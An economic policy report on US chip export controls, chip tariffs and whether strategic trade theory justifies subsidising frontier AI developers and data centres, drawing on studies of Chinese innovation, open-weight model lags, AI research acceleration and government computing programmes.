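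The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent from their earlier average. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not replace all of the lost imports. The firms raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

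The comparison is imperfect because officials chose which products to drop from the list based on their military usefulness, the size of American exports and whether China could buy them elsewhere. The products that stayed on the list may therefore have belonged to industries the Chinese government was already trying to build up. Liu and colleagues adjust for conditions in each firm's county in each year, which would remove the effect of local subsidies but not of national support for a particular industry. Higher research spending is also partly a cost of the controls, because firms had to develop things they used to buy.

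In *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect for firms on the US government's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. They identified 182 sanctioned Chinese firms in a global patent database and compared them with similar firms that were not on the list. Sanctioned firms filed fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms that already held many patents were less affected.

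Differences in policy and timing help reconcile these results. The 2007 rule cut off firms' access to certain products, which gave them a reason to invent substitutes. Entity listing also cut firms off from American research partners, which made inventing harder. Liu and colleagues followed firms until 2013, long enough for new research to produce patents. Most of the listings that Cao and colleagues studied came in 2018 or later and their data end in 2021, which left less time for patents to appear. Both teams also found more patenting further up the supply chain. In the World Bank study, patenting rose modestly in the Chinese fields whose technology the sanctioned fields had used.

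Neither study measures whether China can make a competitive chip. Firms can patent many partial solutions without being able to manufacture anything at a reasonable cost, and Chinese authorities have at times paid firms to file patents. To avoid attention, a sanctioned firm might stop publishing its inventions. Most of the goods in the 2007 study were much easier to replace than an ASML machine or an Nvidia processor.

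### Sales by other countries

A more immediate problem shown in trade data is that other countries may sell what the United States won't. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, used monthly exports of 32 types of product from January 2017 to August 2024. It compared products that four rounds of American controls covered with products and destinations that the controls did not affect.

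American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent under the controls, about as much as they would have under an export tax of 4 to 7 percent. The controls had no clear effect on American exports of chipmaking equipment. But other producers' equipment exports to China rose by 66 percent on average, or roughly $11 billion a year. The European Union's rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent, and Singapore's also increased. Taiwan's exports of chips and equipment fell. The increase in equipment sales appeared about eight months after a control took effect.

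South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers similarly gained sales after the 1986 agreement with Japan. The increase in China's equipment imports does not prove that China obtained the machines the controls were meant to deny it, because customs categories mix advanced tools with tools for older chips, which China was free to buy. Chinese firms may also have stockpiled equipment before Japan and the Netherlands tightened their rules in 2023, and Chinese subsidies were paying for new plants throughout the period. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that controls work better when allies adopt them together, which is reasonable even if part of the increase has other causes.

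### Costs to American firms

Controls can also hurt the exporters. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It uses the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia to study how controls affect firms. Affected firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, as intended, but they also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Counting only the lost sales to the target country therefore understates the cost. Russia was a small market for American technology, though, so the size of the effect may be very different for China.

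Two widely cited reports on chipmakers seem to contradict each other. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at 30 leading chip companies. Firms affected by the October 2022 controls raised their research spending by 68 percent from the two years before the controls to the two years after, while unaffected firms raised theirs by 27 percent. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* puts the cost of controls at $77 billion in sales and about $14 billion in research spending in the first year.

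The CSIS report does not show that controls are harmless. The affected firms sold AI chips and the equipment to make them, and, as the report acknowledges, they did well because of the AI boom. They might have grown faster without the controls. The report's sample was also limited to the 30 companies in a stock index in September 2024, so it leaves out any firm that had done badly enough to drop out of the index by then.

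ITIF's $77 billion figure is the value of all American chip sales to China in 2024, because the scenario assumes that the United States loses all of them. ITIF acknowledges that the actual controls are much narrower. In its mildest scenario, firms lose a tenth of their Chinese sales, or about $8 billion. ITIF also assumes that firms cut research in proportion to revenue. That may be roughly right in a normal market, but when AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other buyers much of what it can't sell to China. The two reports are compatible, because limited controls did little visible damage during a boom, but a complete break with China could still do a great deal.

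### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

The chip controls are supposed to limit China's compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. China has much less of it than the United States. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 percent. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide theirs.

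Chinese production hasn't closed the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since, but BIS approved more than four times that number of H200s and other chips in the six months to May 2026, and FDD considers the H200 far more advanced than any Chinese competitor. High-bandwidth memory is an important bottleneck for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service. The requests for 3.4 million chips also suggest that Chinese companies did not regard domestic chips as good substitutes, though some may have asked for more than they needed, expecting to get fewer.

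Chinese developers have nonetheless found ways to build strong models. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with the connection between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. The November 2026 rule is meant to limit this by requiring a licence when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H200s. It also requires licences for chip exports to five countries where officials fear diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). It is too early to know how well the rule will work.

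The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, but they have not kept the best Chinese models more than months behind the best American ones. A shortage may limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model. No study has isolated the effect of the controls on AI models, and doing so will be harder now that the Chinese government restricts imports of the same chips. If it had accepted the H200s in Hong Kong, Chinese companies could have had several times as much new computing power in 2026 as they seem to have received. Chinese policy now restricts the supply of those chips more than American policy does.

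### Whether slowing China makes AI safer

People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI disagree about chip controls. Supporters think controls give developers more time to test dangerous models. A developer with a six-month lead could spend several months on testing without a rival overtaking it. If only a few countries can train the most capable models, fewer governments have to agree on limits. Chips are also easier to count than software, so control over their supply could help enforce an agreement.

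Opponents answer that nothing in the controls makes American companies use the time gained for safety work. A company that slows down because it is ahead of China may fall behind an American rival. Controls may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to hold their country back, which would make them less likely to accept joint limits. And if controls push China to build its own chip industry faster, the United States loses its leverage just as AI becomes more dangerous.

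The effect of the controls depends heavily on what China would have done without them. Its government adopted a plan to lead the world in chips in 2014, eight years before the main controls, so it would have tried to become self-sufficient anyway. But private firms respond to what they can buy, and in the 2007 study the increase in innovation came mostly from firms that the state did not own. If Chinese AI companies would otherwise have kept buying from Nvidia, controls give domestic chipmakers large customers and experience producing for them. The controls then still delay China, but only temporarily, and the value of the delay depends on whether dangerous AI arrives before China catches up in chips.

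Frequent changes in American policy weaken the case for controls on either view. The government restricted exports of the H20 chip to China, then approved them for a share of the proceeds, and then allowed exports of a much better chip. Chinese companies had time to stockpile between announcements and good reason not to rely on American suppliers, but they could still buy some of the chips that would keep them competitive.

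### Mineral controls and chip tariffs

China controls bottlenecks too. It refines most of the world's gallium and germanium, which some chips require, and makes most rare-earth magnets. The Chinese government has restricted exports of all three to retaliate against American controls. This worked at least once, in July 2025, when BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms. China announced further mineral restrictions in October 2025 and then suspended them until November 2026, according to JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. A country that uses one bottleneck has to expect others to use theirs, and the magnet dispute shows that governments can trade away security controls.

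Unlike export controls, American chip tariffs are mainly meant to move production to the United States, and much of the pressure falls on allies. The 25 percent tariff of January 2026 exempts chips for American data centres. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports is now on* that $143.2 billion of processing units therefore entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. A government review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but officials had not published it by late August, according to Stan (2026) in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

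In December 2026 the administration was threatening Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless they made more chips in the United States. Export controls can work against that goal. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory-chip plants in New York. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that Solidigm cancelled them after struggling to get American permission to ship equipment to its existing plant in China.

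## Whether the theory fits frontier AI and its data centres

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs enormous numbers of the best chips, and governments now treat it as a strategic industry. It seems to fit strategic trade theory well because few firms lead the market and entry is expensive. Three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead worldwide, and a handful of Chinese firms follow. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, at $38 billion. But a subsidy can shift profits only if the profits last and foreign firms would otherwise earn them, and it works badly if the knowledge it pays for leaks abroad.

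### How long profits last

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that revenue per employee was roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, higher than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000 list of the largest public companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue has to cover this spending and salaries and still repay investors, so high revenue alone doesn't show that Anthropic earns more than a normal return.

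The price of a given level of AI performance falls very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, by 66 percent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium until competition and better technology bring the price down, which would make the profit from any one model short-lived.

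Lower prices don't always reduce a developer's profits, because its costs fall too. For this reason, Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, threaten the leaders less than people think. A frontier developer can sell last year's performance at a low price alongside its best current model. It could also earn lasting profits from a series of short leads if it keeps releasing the next model first.

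Open-weight models still limit what a leader can charge. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first matched the best open-weight ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. On its own index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for. A customer's own work is probably more like a private test.

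The companies that build data centres are betting on large profits. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to invest about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft invested more than their operations brought in. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their combined free cash flow over twelve months was about $62 billion, 70 percent less than a year earlier. The companies may foresee years of high profits, but they may also be in a race where each spends so much to win the market that little profit remains.

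A subsidy for this spending would probably lead to little extra investment. Paying a tenth of the four companies' bill would cost up to $74 billion a year, nearly twice the CHIPS Act's total funding for plants, and most of it would go to data centres they already plan to build. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60 percent of the cost of owning and running an AI data centre. While chips are scarce, Nvidia and its suppliers could keep part of any subsidy by raising their prices. Some of that profit would stay in the country if the US government paid the subsidy, but most of it would go abroad if a European government did.

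### Rivals in the same country

In Brander and Spencer's model, a subsidy works by making a foreign firm produce less. Anthropic's closest rivals are American, so if one developer gained from a subsidy, much of that gain would come from another American firm.

In the Brander–Spencer example, the best policy depends on the number of home firms. The home country's income is highest when its firms make 30 units in total. One home firm facing one foreign firm makes only 20, so a subsidy helps. Two home firms facing one foreign firm make 15 each, or 30 in total, so the best subsidy is zero. Three home firms make 12 each, or 36 in total, and compete away some of their own profits. An export tax of 5 per unit then cuts their output to 30 and raises the country's income from 432 to 450.

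If there are also three equally good foreign firms, a subsidy of 2.5 per unit becomes the best policy. The best policy for the United States therefore depends on how many Chinese developers are full competitors. The example leaves out home customers, who would lose from an export tax if it led firms to produce less and learn less. Nobody seriously proposes such a tax for AI, but the case for a subsidy is weak when several leading firms are at home.

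France, by contrast, has one main developer, Mistral. That is the right number of firms for the theory to support a subsidy, but Brander's result on costs weakens that case, because the best subsidy shrinks as the home firm falls further behind its rivals.

### How much learning stays inside the firm

A national subsidy makes more sense if learning builds up inside a firm and foreign rivals can't copy it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently found signs that learning does build up inside Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending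 on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

Unlike a chip, an AI model can help make its own successor. A developer that starts three months ahead and moves at twice its rival's speed will be 15 months ahead after a year, measured at the rival's pace. At 1.1 times the rival's speed, it will be only about four months ahead. But METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. Rivals also use AI in their research, and the lead won't grow if everyone speeds up equally.

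Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders so can't check the estimate, but the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows things its rivals don't. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) points to another possible advantage for closed developers, which may be able to train their models directly on user feedback. This is closer to ordinary learning-by-doing, since the developer with the most customers would learn the most.

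Much of the knowledge still spreads, because developers publish research and staff move between companies. Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists distillation, theft, leaks and buying access through intermediaries among the ways to obtain a capability that a developer withholds.

Open weights spread knowledge even more directly. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese and American researchers work with Chinese open models at similar rates, and that the best versions further trained by other developers often matched or beat the original release. Americans therefore get some of the benefit of Chinese spending on AI. Around major US policy announcements, including export controls, weekly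 copies per open language-model project rose by 0.143 in China and 0.012 in the United States. This is consistent with controls pushing Chinese developers towards open models, but Chinese interest may have been growing faster anyway.

So far, these spillovers have kept followers close. Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the leaders when Moonshot released its weights in the summer of 2026, and that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Two releases are too few to show a trend. A lag in days also understates the gap when the leaders speed up, because they then make more progress each day.

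### Competition in capacity and in prices

The form of competition determines whether a subsidy or Eaton and Grossman's export tax would raise national income. AI has two linked markets, because some companies build data centres and others rent them to train and sell models.

Data centres look more like quantity competition. Companies commit to them years ahead. At the end of the third quarter, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald. Capacity is also short, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. A company with full data centres gains nothing from a price cut, since it can't serve more customers. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that first build capacity and then compete on price can end up with the same output and prices as under quantity competition.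 A subsidy could then work if the other conditions hold.

But this capacity commits a company for only a limited time. About 65 percent of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter went into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. A foreign rival that holds back now can return with better chips before the subsidised ones wear out.

Competition between models looks more like price competition between somewhat different products. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that a customer sends to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million that the model produces. These prices are the same as those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Opus scored 58 on one widely used index and Kimi 55. If customers pay double for such a small difference, they must value something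 else about Opus, such as its reliability or their trust in the company. A subsidy in such a market mainly lowers prices, which hurts both firms. A government that subsidises data centres because capacity is scarce today may find that they open just as a price war begins.

### Claims that the first mover wins

Many supporters of national AI champions say that the first country to build much more capable AI will keep its lead permanently. Their best argument is that AI can help build better AI. If AI does most of the research, a developer with a small lead has better researchers than its rivals and can run many copies of them, so its lead grows. The developer could also keep its best model for its own research instead of selling it, which would prevent rivals from copying the model's answers. Price data and the open-weight lag would then not show the lead, because they cover only publicly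 available models.

The main evidence against this claim is that no AI developer has pulled far ahead yet. A Google memo leaked in 2023 argued that developers had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop a rival from overtaking them. The lead has changed several times since. Research also needs chips and time for experiments, which extra AI researchers can't fully replace. These limits may take a while to matter, though. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

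Even a lasting lead for one firm might be worth less to its country than wide use of AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies by spreading them through their economies. Japan led in memory chips in the 1980s, but it didn't overtake the United States, where computer use spread more widely. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to customers.

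If AI follows this pattern, a country can do well by training workers and helping businesses adopt foreign models, as long as foreign developers keep selling them and competition keeps prices down. But if AI replaces most human work instead of making workers more productive, its owners may keep a much larger share of the value than past innovators did.

### Security claims

A country might want a leading developer for its security even if the investment loses money. A lag of a few months may matter a great deal in a cyberattack, even if it hardly matters to an office worker. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. It also failed to use any of 41 recent flaws in a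 browser engine to run code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so with 20 on average. The testers had switched off safeguards on the closed models, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results.

Two governments that each fund their AI developers to stay ahead face the same prisoner's dilemma as two that subsidise exports. Export subsidies at least give foreign customers cheaper goods, whereas an AI race leaves developers on both sides less time to test dangerous models. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead would be more valuable, but losing testing time would also be more dangerous.

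### What governments provide

Public programmes for AI computing differ greatly in what they offer.

| Programme | What the state provides | Size and progress |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Faster permits, federal land, energy policy | Over 90 recommended actions; the Department of Energy chose four federal sites for data centres in July 2025 |
| Stargate, January 2025 | Political support; the money is mainly private | Up to $500 billion over four years; by September 2025, plans for nearly 7 gigawatts and a first site running in Texas |
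| NAIRR, United States | Shared computing for researchers | Pilot since January 2024; a federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | A public research supercomputer | £225 million; 5,448 Nvidia chips; fully running since July 2025 |
| EU AI Factories | Computing for researchers and start-ups | 19 sites by October 2025; a planned €20 billion fund for up to five much larger "gigafactories" |
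| China's AI plan, 2017, and later programmes | National targets, computing hubs, state investment | Aim of world leadership by 2030; eight regional computing hubs since 2022; a 60 billion yuan AI fund since 2025 |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | State funds, land and energy, with imported chips | A planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi; US approval in November 2025 for up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips for each country's main AI company |

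Faster permits cost taxpayers little and don't require officials to choose a winning firm. They mostly remove an obstacle that governments created, so they correct a regulatory failure rather than a market failure. Data centres cause a market failure when they raise electricity prices for their neighbours or pollute the air. If officials ignore these harms to speed up a permit, the permit becomes a hidden subsidy. Stargate's backers include the Japanese company SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, so part of any profit will leave the United States.

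Shared computers for researchers have the clearest economic justification. Academic research benefits many people who don't pay for it, so private firms fund too little of it. This includes research on AI safety, which can help every developer and the public. None of these programmes is large enough to produce a frontier competitor. Isambard-AI cost less than 1 percent of a one-gigawatt data centre, and the EU's planned €20 billion fund would not cover the full cost of one. The AI Factories also serve start-ups, but the case for spending public money on them is weaker unless investors are turning down sound projects.

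China's 2017 plan set targets for AI research and industry, and later programmes put more weight on use. The AI Plus programme of 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and Jin and colleagues note that it also promotes open-source development. State planning may solve a coordination failure in which power companies, data centres and customers all wait for one another to invest. It can also produce capacity that nobody uses, as Chinese media reported of many local data centres in 2025. Chips remain a limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

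The Gulf states have plenty of capital and cheap energy, so they may have a comparative advantage in running data centres. That is a good reason to build them, but it doesn't require a subsidy, because private investors can see the advantage too. State funds might correct a market failure if private investors avoid projects that take years to pay off. State funding doesn't make the Gulf independent, though, because the United States decides how many of the best chips the region can buy.

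### The June 2026 licensing order

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The department authorised release to specific trusted partners the same month. By early September, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, on public sale.

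Before the order, the risk of losing access to foreign AI was mostly theoretical. That risk now gives other governments a reason to build national capacity whether or not it is profitable, but it doesn't make frontier development any cheaper. The cost of frontier development grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier models. Even at the lower growth rate, a country that could just afford to compete this year would need eight times as much money in three years.

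Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper forms of protection, including access guaranteed by agreements with the producing countries, shared regional capacity and open-weight models run on domestic computers. A government can't switch off a model that another country has already downloaded, and a model three months behind the frontier can keep most services running. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Running it for many users takes a lot of advanced chips, which most countries buy from American companies.

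The order may also have hurt American developers. A foreign customer that has lost access once has good reason to keep a Chinese model ready or switch to it. Like the export ban in the Brander–Spencer example, such orders give foreign rivals customers that a subsidy is meant to win for domestic firms.
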